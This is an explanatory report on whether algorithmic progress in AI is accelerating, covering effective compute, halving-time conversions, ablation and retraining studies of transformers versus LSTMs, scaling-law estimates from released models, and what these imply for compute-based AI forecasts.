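# Is algorithmic progress in AI speeding up, and what would that change in compute-based forecasts?

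## What a constant or a growing rate of algorithmic progress means

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation developers need to train a system to a given level of ability. It comes from better network designs, training procedures and rules for spending a computing budget. The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A smaller advance came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that correcting this cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

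Many forecasts of when future AI systems will arrive combine growth in computing power with growth in algorithmic efficiency, and they often assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate for decades. The assumed rate may be too low, or the true rate may be rising. Either mistake would make the forecast date too late, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

### Training compute and effective compute

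Training compute, written C here, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the largest training run as of 2023 at around 10^25 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to figures from its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家).

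Algorithmic efficiency, A, is how much capability each unit of training compute yields, relative to a base year in which A equals 1. Effective compute, E, is the product of the two:

E = A × C

Suppose a laboratory trains a model in the base year with 10^25 FLOP. A year later, its researchers can reach the same scores with a third of that compute, so A has risen to 3. They train a new model with four times as much compute as before, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so its effective compute is 3 × 4 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The new model should then be about as capable as one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP using base-year methods.

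Nobody trains that second model, so effective compute always has to be inferred. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. This is false for scale-dependent improvements, which save a larger proportion in larger runs.

Logarithms make these rates easier to combine, because factors that multiply in ordinary numbers add in logarithms (log E = log A + log C). A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM). In the example, algorithms contributed 0.48 OOM over the year and extra compute contributed 0.60, for a total of 1.08.

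### Straight lines and bent ones

A constant rate of algorithmic progress means exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it goes from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, so the yearly gains (2, then 6, then 18) grow even though the rate stays the same. Ho and colleagues assume this in their statistical model, where algorithmic progress enters as a "constant exponential trend" that multiplies the effective size of both the network and its training data. Such a model can estimate the slope of the line but not whether the slope changes over time, because the equation has no term for such a change.

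So whether algorithmic progress is speeding up is a question about the shape of log A. With t in years, a simple description is

log₁₀ A(t) = g·t + ½·k·t²

where g is the starting rate in OOM a year and k is the curvature, the amount by which that rate itself changes each year. A constant rate means k = 0. A positive k means acceleration in the sense that matters for forecasts, and a negative k means that progress is slowing even though A may still be rising fast.

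Real data may not follow such a neat curve. The invented series below show algorithmic efficiency under four patterns that people tend to confuse when they say progress is "accelerating".

| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (3x every year) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 6,561 |
| One-off jump (an extra 5x in year 3, otherwise 3x) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 135 | 405 | 1,215 | 32,805 |
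| Lasting change of slope (3x, then 6x from year 3) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 54 | 324 | 1,944 | 419,904 |
| Continuously rising rate (the multiple grows by a third each year) | 1 | 3 | 12 | 64 | 455 | 4,315 | about 21 million |

These patterns are easy to tell apart by year 8. But in year 4 the jump, the change of slope and the rising rate have reached 405, 324 and 455, which are within a factor of 1.4 of one another. Published estimates of a single year's progress are much less certain than that. The error bars on the estimates Epoch AI collected for its newsletter ran from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Short windows can also put the patterns in the wrong order. An analyst who looked only at years 2 to 4 would compute 6.7x a year for the one-off jump and 6x for the lasting change of slope, and would conclude that the jump was the stronger trend, even though its underlying rate never changed.

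A forecaster who assumes 2x a year when progress is actually a steady 3x will be short by a factor of 7.6 after five years and about 26 after eight. On the log scale, this shortfall widens by the same 0.18 OOM every year, and raising the assumed rate to 3x corrects it. A forecaster who assumes a steady 3x when progress actually follows the last row of the table starts out exactly right, but is short by a factor of 18 after five years and about 3,100 after eight. On the log scale, this shortfall grows roughly with the square of time, so no other constant rate would correct the forecast at every date. The forecast needs a curvature term, which a second-derivative correction supplies.

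### Converting between units

Researchers report the rate of algorithmic progress in several ways. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance to fall by half, which is also how long algorithmic efficiency takes to double. If the halving time is h months, efficiency multiplies by 2^(12/h) each year, or grows by about 3.6/h orders of magnitude (OOM) a year.

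| Halving time | Yearly multiple | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 1.3x | 0.12 |
| 16 months | 1.7x | 0.23 |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 0.45 |
| 7.6 months | 3x | 0.48 |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 1.00 |

The 8-month row is the central estimate from Ho and colleagues for 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to 1.8x to 5.3x per year, so the data only loosely constrain even the average rate, let alone whether that rate is changing.

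Two halving times can agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of 8, 6 and 7½ months and argues that they measure different things. The first two are for the cost of training a model, while the third is for the cost of running a trained model.

### Frontier and catch-up, algorithms and software

Catch-up progress means using less compute to reproduce a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress means using better methods to reach new capabilities at the leading edge. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2020 summary of research on image classifiers. It borrowed the chip industry's term "tick-tock" to describe how a new capability first takes a great deal of compute, and refined versions then become much more efficient to deploy.

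Catch-up is easier to measure than progress at the frontier because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing what old methods would have achieved with today's training compute. Researchers usually estimate this by training a family of small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

The catch-up rate can be much higher than the frontier rate, as distillation shows. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of its parent model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. That is a roughly thirtyfold gain in catch-up. Distillation helps very little at the frontier, because a developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP cannot use it to get past that model. A forecast of when a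 new capability will first appear should therefore use a frontier rate rather than a catch-up rate.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on what counts as an algorithm. Ho and colleagues count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or teach it to reason at length before it answers. Software progress is a wider category that also includes post-training, better data and better tooling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to explain that gain, and better training data may account for much of it. This is partly why Epoch AI prefers the wider term in its newsletter.

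These distinctions affect how to interpret a rise in the published estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates catch-up progress in 2023 to 2025 at 16x to 60x a year, compared with the older estimate of 3x. The newer estimate covers later years, includes post-training and uses a different method, and only the difference in years bears on whether progress has accelerated. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, about 10x a year with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, also includes post-training, which the 3x did not. The newsletter says that progress may have sped up in recent years, but it doesn't claim that the higher figure establishes this.

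### Four yardsticks of performance

Every rate so far has presupposed "a given level of performance", and researchers measure performance in at least four ways.

The oldest performance measure in this literature is prediction loss, which is how badly a model does, on average, at guessing the next piece of a text. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Loss measures the raw pretrained model, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

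A benchmark score is the share of questions or tasks in a fixed test that a model gets right. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information, since models of very different ability can all get them. Epoch AI finds that a typical benchmark reaches its ceiling within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round that ceiling. It stitches together many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's description, and infers how hard each one is from the models that took several. The result is a single scale with an arbitrary zero and arbitrary units: Epoch AI fixed it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. A slope of so many points a year means nothing by itself, but a change in the slope is meant to indicate faster or slower progress. Anthropic computes its own version, AECI, which the evaluation group METR used in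 a study of the company, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR's own measure is the time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long an AI system can work alone, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and one of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), admits to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR has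 since added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

Measures of progress can differ widely. In Kaplan's figures, as reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but their AECI scores are 127 and 142.5. Progress from GPT-4o to o1 therefore looks close to zero by loss but large by AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but its AECI of 137 is below o1's.

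*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that capability scales have no natural units, and that the acceleration visible in 2024 on both ECI and the time horizon may be a shared artefact of measurement. This is a serious objection to inferring acceleration from curves of capability over time, because stretching one end of a scale can bend a straight line. It is a weaker objection to estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which is a ratio of two amounts of compute at the same score and doesn't change when the score is relabelled. Those estimates still depend on which measure of capability is chosen and on compute figures that are hard to obtain.

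### How a forecast gets its date

To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster estimates the effective compute a system would need to have a given capability, counts the orders of magnitude (OOM) between that and the largest effective compute available today, and divides by the yearly growth of effective compute in OOM. If the gap is 6 OOM, and each year training compute grows 4x and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the wait is 6 / (0.60 + 0.48), or 5.6 years. If algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.3x a year, the wait is 8.4 years. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast broadly works this way, as does a later Epoch AI model of when "transformative" AI, meaning AI whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution, will arrive. Epoch AI's model starts from 0.4 OOM of algorithmic progress a year, a figure from image recognition, adjusts it for the change of field, and limits the total gain. The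 growth rate of efficiency approaches zero near that limit, so the model allows algorithmic progress to slow down but not to speed up.

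## What retraining and ablation experiments show

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train models with old and new methods and count the operations each method needs to reach the same result. Experimenters know the training compute because they run the training themselves, and they can change one method at a time. But they can rarely afford to train large models, so they may miss much of the benefit of improvements that save more compute at larger scales.

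### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares how much training compute image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra used this figure as a reference point in her 2020 forecast.

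Six record-holding networks are too few to show whether efficiency growth sped up or slowed down, because the measurements are so noisy. Savings reached 4.3x with GoogLeNet in 2014, 21x with ShuffleNet in 2017 and 44x in 2019, so efficiency grew about 2.1x a year at first, then 1.7x, then 1.4x. But AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the total saving would have been 30x if its makers had stopped there. This correction lowers GoogLeNet's saving to about 3x and the first growth rate to 1.7x a year, without changing the later rates. About half of the apparent slowdown then disappears. Smoothing the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training also often changed the measured saving by a factor of two to four.

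The exact benchmark and threshold also matter, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. But when Hernandez and Brown tried one harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of the later network ResNet-50, they found nearly the same halving time, 17 months.

A fixed and easy target may understate progress at the frontier. The measurement starts with the first network to reach the target, so it leaves out the compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown suspect that these first-time savings are the larger part of progress. In Go, they estimate, scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Nobody runs that experiment, so nobody measures the saving. The designers of later networks were also aiming for the best final accuracy and had no reason to make their networks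 reach AlexNet's level quickly.

Hernandez and Brown found faster progress outside image recognition. The compute needed for a given quality of machine translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. That comparison was between Seq2Seq, which used a kind of network called an LSTM, and the newer transformer. Replacing LSTMs with transformers is also the largest factor in the later findings on language models.

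### Taking a language model apart

Ho and colleagues estimated a trend that implies language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced that gain. They have since revised the paper and changed several of its numbers.

The first experiments were ablations, which replaced one component at a time in a modern transformer with its older counterpart and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most components mattered little. The learning-rate schedule made a difference of under 5%. Adam, the usual rule for updating a network's weights, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older rule.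 Normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced it by a factor of 1.87 when applied before each layer instead of after it.

The efficiency gains also overlap. Multiplying the gains from each individual change between an LSTM and a modern transformer gives 21.7x, but making all the changes at once gained only 7.9x. A forecaster who multiplies published improvements together will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

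Gundlach and colleagues used other studies' estimate of about 2x for mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Even with allowances for better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces, the total for small models stayed below 100x, which left more than two orders of magnitude unexplained.

### A change of slope

Most of the missing factor appeared when they varied the size of the models. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory of what came before. It was the leading design for language until the transformer arrived in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers, and fitted each family with a curve of the form

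loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It came out at 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

LSTM compute / transformer compute = constant × (transformer compute)^0.39

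because 0.093 / 0.067 − 1 is about 0.39. With equal exponents the ratio would be the same at every scale. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the first version of the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. The revision puts the same two points at 7.9 and 29.

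The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, but the refinements that followed it seem not to be. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components to their 2017 form, and its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one's. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also reports that savings are more often constant across scales. It lists the transformer and mixture-of-experts as exceptions, and adds a new technique, Untied-Grow, whose saving rises with scale to 1.55x at 10^20 FLOP.

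The 2022 move from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling corrected how developers split compute between model size and training text. Its benefit also depends on scale, but for a different reason. Under the older rule, the number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. The newer rule increases both at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results at modest scales, but the older one wastes more compute as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a compute saving of about 1.2x for a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.4x at 10^22 and 7x at 10^23.

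When the results are extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a 352x efficiency gain, Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7x, and the remaining inventions for about 2.6x. The total gain since 2012 is 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year, and the transformer and the rebalancing make up 88% of it on a log scale. This total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x estimate, and the obvious candidates for the difference are better data and untested methods.

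### How compute growth shows up as algorithmic progress

Suppose nobody had improved on the transformer after 2017, and developers had only trained it with more compute each year. If that compute had grown about 4.1x a year, as it did for notable models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7x, a year. (Gundlach and colleagues' own figure is 63% a year.) An analyst who compared each year's models with an LSTM would have recorded steady exponential progress in algorithms.

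In orders of magnitude a year, the relation is

measured algorithmic progress = 0.39 × growth of training compute + progress from new methods

A change in the growth of compute therefore bends the measured trend, even if researchers keep finding new methods at the same pace.

| Growth of training compute | Apparent algorithmic progress from the transformer alone |
|---|---|
| 10x a year | 2.4x a year |
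| 4.1x a year | 1.7x a year |
| 2x a year | 1.3x a year |
| none | none |

If developers slowed the growth of training compute from 4.1x to 2x a year because money or chips ran short, measured algorithmic progress would slow for reasons unrelated to research. A surge in spending would likewise make progress appear to accelerate. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth, but keeps an efficiency rate measured while compute was growing fast, would therefore overstate the efficiency gains available to the smaller training runs.

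Holding compute fixed removes the effect. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two total gains for 2017 to 2025 from the first version of the Gundlach paper. The gain was 21,400x along the rising frontier of compute, a halving time of about 7 months, and 155x for training runs held at 10^18 FLOP, a halving time of about 13 months. The 155x figure is rough, since another passage in that version gives a gain of only 20x at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155x also came from the transformer itself, and progress at fixed compute since 2017 has otherwise been very slow.

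The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of scale. If mixture-of-experts always saves 2x over an ordinary "dense" transformer, then the same series of models improves by 63% a year measured against an LSTM and by 0% a year measured against the dense transformer. Both figures are correct, but only the second is useful to someone who already uses a transformer. Forethought doubts that the 2x is constant. It cites two later studies, one that found a 7x saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20x at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but in both it grows with scale, which would make the total depend even more on compute.

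Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme case to show what would happen if compute stopped growing. In it, capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the level of algorithms and C is compute. While A is smaller than C, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds C, they add nothing until compute catches up, so with compute fixed, capability stalls at C². They also caution against projecting the past too literally, because researchers may have found methods that favour large training runs only because they were preparing for large runs. With compute fixed, they might look for and find methods that get more out of small runs.

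### How much the extrapolation can bear

These conclusions all depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, as Epoch AI points out, but the conclusions concern models trained with up to 10^23. Over that range, small errors in the scaling exponents have large effects. Between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP, the transformer's advantage grows 213-fold if the LSTM's exponent is 0.067, but only 56-fold if it is 0.072. When Gundlach and colleagues vary their assumptions, the estimated total efficiency gain since 2012 ranges from 485x to 35,860x in one test and from 17x to 2.16 million in a looser one. Over eleven years, those ranges equal annual gains of 1.8x to 2.6x and 1.3x to 3.8x. Their own revision halved the central estimate for the same period, which had been 6,930x.

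The experiments may also overstate the transformer's advantage, because engineers have spent years learning how to tune transformers at scale and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. If so, scale-dependence would explain less of the historical trend than they calculate, and other inventions would have to explain more.

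The study tested a short list of inventions, ran no experiments on training data, and left out post-training. Its main period ends in 2023, before reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI estimates that these brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Several components that barely reduce the operation count are valuable for other reasons, such as keeping a long training run from breaking down. Epoch AI's newsletter also reports that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence does not easily explain. The newsletter attributes the improvement to better data.

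### Data, and everything else

In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested the data explanation directly. They combined public model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with public text collections from the same years, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better recipes reduced the compute needed by 3.7x (1.24x a year), and better data reduced it by 12x (1.51x a year).

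Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest pair reduced the compute needed by 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. This is about a third of the 44x that multiplying the separate reductions would give, so the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found among components seems to exist between models and data as well. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but effects that add in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute.

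A rate of 1.57x a year is well below the 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han think part of the difference is that their models were too small to benefit from many of the newer methods. Small experiments may instead exaggerate the gains from data filtering, because a small model has little capacity and the choice of text matters more, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Filtering would then be a scale-dependent improvement that loses value at the frontier.

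In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by listing individual improvements. He says he is not an expert on training language models, and several of his numbers are guesses. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he credits changes to the core learning algorithm with less than 10x in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows 2x to 3x for mixture-of-experts, up to 1.5x for minor components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2x for tricks they left out.

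Byrnes attributes the rest of the progress to four other sources. The first is inventions that let models handle long texts without running out of memory, which he considers very important but can't quantify. The second is engineering for particular chips, which might gain 20x over a careless first attempt but can't sustain an exponential trend, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip. The third is better data, which raises efficiency by an amount he doesn't estimate. The fourth is changes such as reasoning and the ability to handle images, which he thinks a measure of efficiency hardly captures.

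As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, an open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes tentatively splits this into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the core algorithm, 2.5x from chip-level engineering and 8x from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year. Cunningham and colleagues look at the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss, and attribute a 700-fold reduction since 2019 to algorithms. That would be about 2.5x a year. The two estimates of the total saving differ by a factor of seven, even though both are for GPT-2.

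### Looking for a change of rate

Separating changes in the rate of algorithmic progress from the growth of compute would require training a series of dated methods with the same amount of compute, then repeating the whole series with more. Patel and Han's grid comes closest, with seven model recipes and seven text collections at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. But its results are erratic from year to year. GPT-NeoX did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at 10^19 FLOP. The Pile, a large and varied text collection, did much worse than the 2019 collection it followed, perhaps because models trained on ordinary web prose score better on the benchmarks. Each combination in the full grid also comes from a single training run. The results are therefore too noisy to show how the yearly rate changed, though they can still support an average over six years.

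The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that algorithmic progress at fixed compute came in jumps, with one large step in 2017 and scattered small ones. Any period that includes 2017 will therefore show fast progress, and any later period will show slow progress. This is weak evidence against a rising rate of progress in pre-training up to 2023; it is weak because the inventory of algorithmic changes is incomplete. Compute savings at the frontier kept growing, mostly because training runs got larger.

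Reasoning training may have changed the rate since then, but retraining experiments are poorly suited to finding out, because researchers can afford to retrain only small models, and reasoning training works worst on those. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successes, so a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn anything. Forethought cites several studies in which small models levelled off far below larger ones.

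## What the record of released models shows

Researchers cannot afford to retrain the largest language models, but they can study the ones that companies have released. Hundreds have appeared since 2012, and for many of them the release date, test scores and a rough figure for training compute are public. An analyst can use these records to infer how much of the improvement came from better methods. But methods improved while compute grew for a decade, and nobody varied the two separately, so every estimate depends on how the analyst divides the improvement between them.

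### Adding time to a scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu developed the main method on image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They fitted a statistical model in which performance depends on compute, data and date, rather than retraining old networks. According to Ho and colleagues, who later applied the method to text, the 2022 paper's estimate was that the required compute halved every nine months, compared with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured. Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that a comparison at one fixed accuracy target can be unreliable. The halving time was 7.7 months for classifiers that got 60% of images right at the first guess, but 0.67 months at 88%, which would be about a 250,000-fold reduction in a year. Only the newest networks could reach 88%, so that estimate depends on a few releases close together in time.

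For language models, Ho and colleagues start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its size and its training data:

loss = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. They then assume that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text:

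effective N = N × e^(n·t) and effective D = D × e^(d·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates of progress. This step introduces the assumption of constant rates, because n and d each have a single value for all of 2012 to 2023.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates, n and d, add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The central fitted values are about 0.06 for n and 0.90 for d. Their sum, 0.96 in natural logarithms, corresponds to 2.6x a year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also refit the model to many random resamples of the data and report a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split between n and d is much less reliable than the sum. When one rate is higher in a resample, the other is lower, and neither differs from zero by the usual statistical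 standard.

Ho and colleagues took data from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had enough information to use 231 models, which they compared by perplexity on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

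Some reasonable choices move the estimate further. When a developer trains a model on the same text several times, an analyst can count that text once or count every pass. Counting every pass, and dropping models whose number of passes is unknown, shortens the halving time to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months. A recalculation on updated data in Epoch AI's newsletter keeps the central rate of 3x a year but widens the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

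Ho and colleagues also tried a cruder check that needs no equation. They looked for later models that matched a known model's performance with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. These correspond to efficiency gains of 1.7x, 4.1x and 3.3x a year, so the estimated rate can more than double depending on the reference model.

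### Letting the rate change

Ho and colleagues tested for acceleration by giving the equation one rate of progress before a cutoff year and another after it, using each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Estimated progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was large only for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years. They conclude that this is not strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but that they have too little data to rule out a smaller one.

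The arrival of the transformer in 2017 may explain part of that result. A cutoff at the start of that year puts the whole gain from it in the later period, which makes progress in that period look fast. Moving the cutoff to 2018 puts the gain in the earlier period and removes most of the difference. But a 2016 cutoff also leaves the transformer in the later period, and it shows no comparable gap. Data from before 2017 are sparse, so the 2017 result may be noise.

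Progress could also change the exponents α and β, so that each extra unit of compute improves a model more than it used to. This would be a scale-dependent improvement like the one Gundlach and colleagues measured when they compared transformers with LSTMs. Ho and colleagues found almost no sign of it in the record of released models. A version of their equation in which all progress came through changing exponents predicted unseen models about as badly as a version with no algorithmic progress. Adding changing exponents to the preferred equation did not improve its predictions, and neither did giving transformers their own exponents.

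The retraining experiments directly measured a difference in exponents, though only on small models, so the published record is probably too noisy to reveal the change.

The two methods also give different estimates of how much compute the transformer saves. Ho and colleagues put the saving at 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 46x, and find nearly the same figure at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^25. In their equation, the transformer cuts the loss by the same proportion at every size, so the estimated saving can grow only a little with scale. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the saving grow with scale, estimate 352x.

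Ho and colleagues credit better methods with about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only about 13% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and Gopher, which DeepMind built in 2021. Faster growth in compute can lower this share even if methods keep improving at the same rate, and developers were scaling up faster than before, with training compute doubling roughly every six months. Ho and colleagues prefer this explanation to a decline in innovation because their cutoff tests show no slowdown after 2018.

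### Estimates for models released since 2023

Later studies replace prediction loss with benchmark scores or time horizons, which lets them include some of the gains from post-training. Aaron Scher's estimate for MIRI, 16x to 60x a year, uses the simplest method. Scher took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a series of thresholds. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress at that level.

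The slopes range from 2x to about 30,000x a year, with a median of 16x. Their average, weighted by Scher's judgement of each line's reliability, is 57x. His overall forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

One critic objected that the result was mainly due to two models, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many observers believe that their developers made up for weak methods with a great deal of compute. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, a more efficient laboratory can soon match it with much less compute, and the fitted line then includes the gap between the two laboratories as if it were progress over time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed the same threshold as Grok 3 about a week later, with far less estimated compute. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average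 fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause.

GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass each of the four lowest thresholds, because weaker predecessors lack either a score or a compute estimate. Some of the trend lines for these thresholds therefore start from a model that was larger than necessary, which exaggerates the later savings. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering. This replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use, which the analysis does not count.

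Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried much the same method and got a median of 10x a year, with individual results from 2x to 400x. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix. It can give implausible rates when two models are released close together. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million times a year.

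Their main method first works out how much compute is worth, using the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Models from one family share a recipe and differ mostly in compute, so comparing them gives k. With k in hand, Ho, Denain and colleagues can calculate b for each frontier model and see how fast it rises. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute that would have produced the same rise is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

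Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is 5x a year from the original Llama, 4x from Llama 2 and 20x from Llama 3.1. Capability rose least with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the general improvement to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust that family less than the others but had no strong reason to leave it out. Across all three families, the intervals run from 1x to 50x a year.

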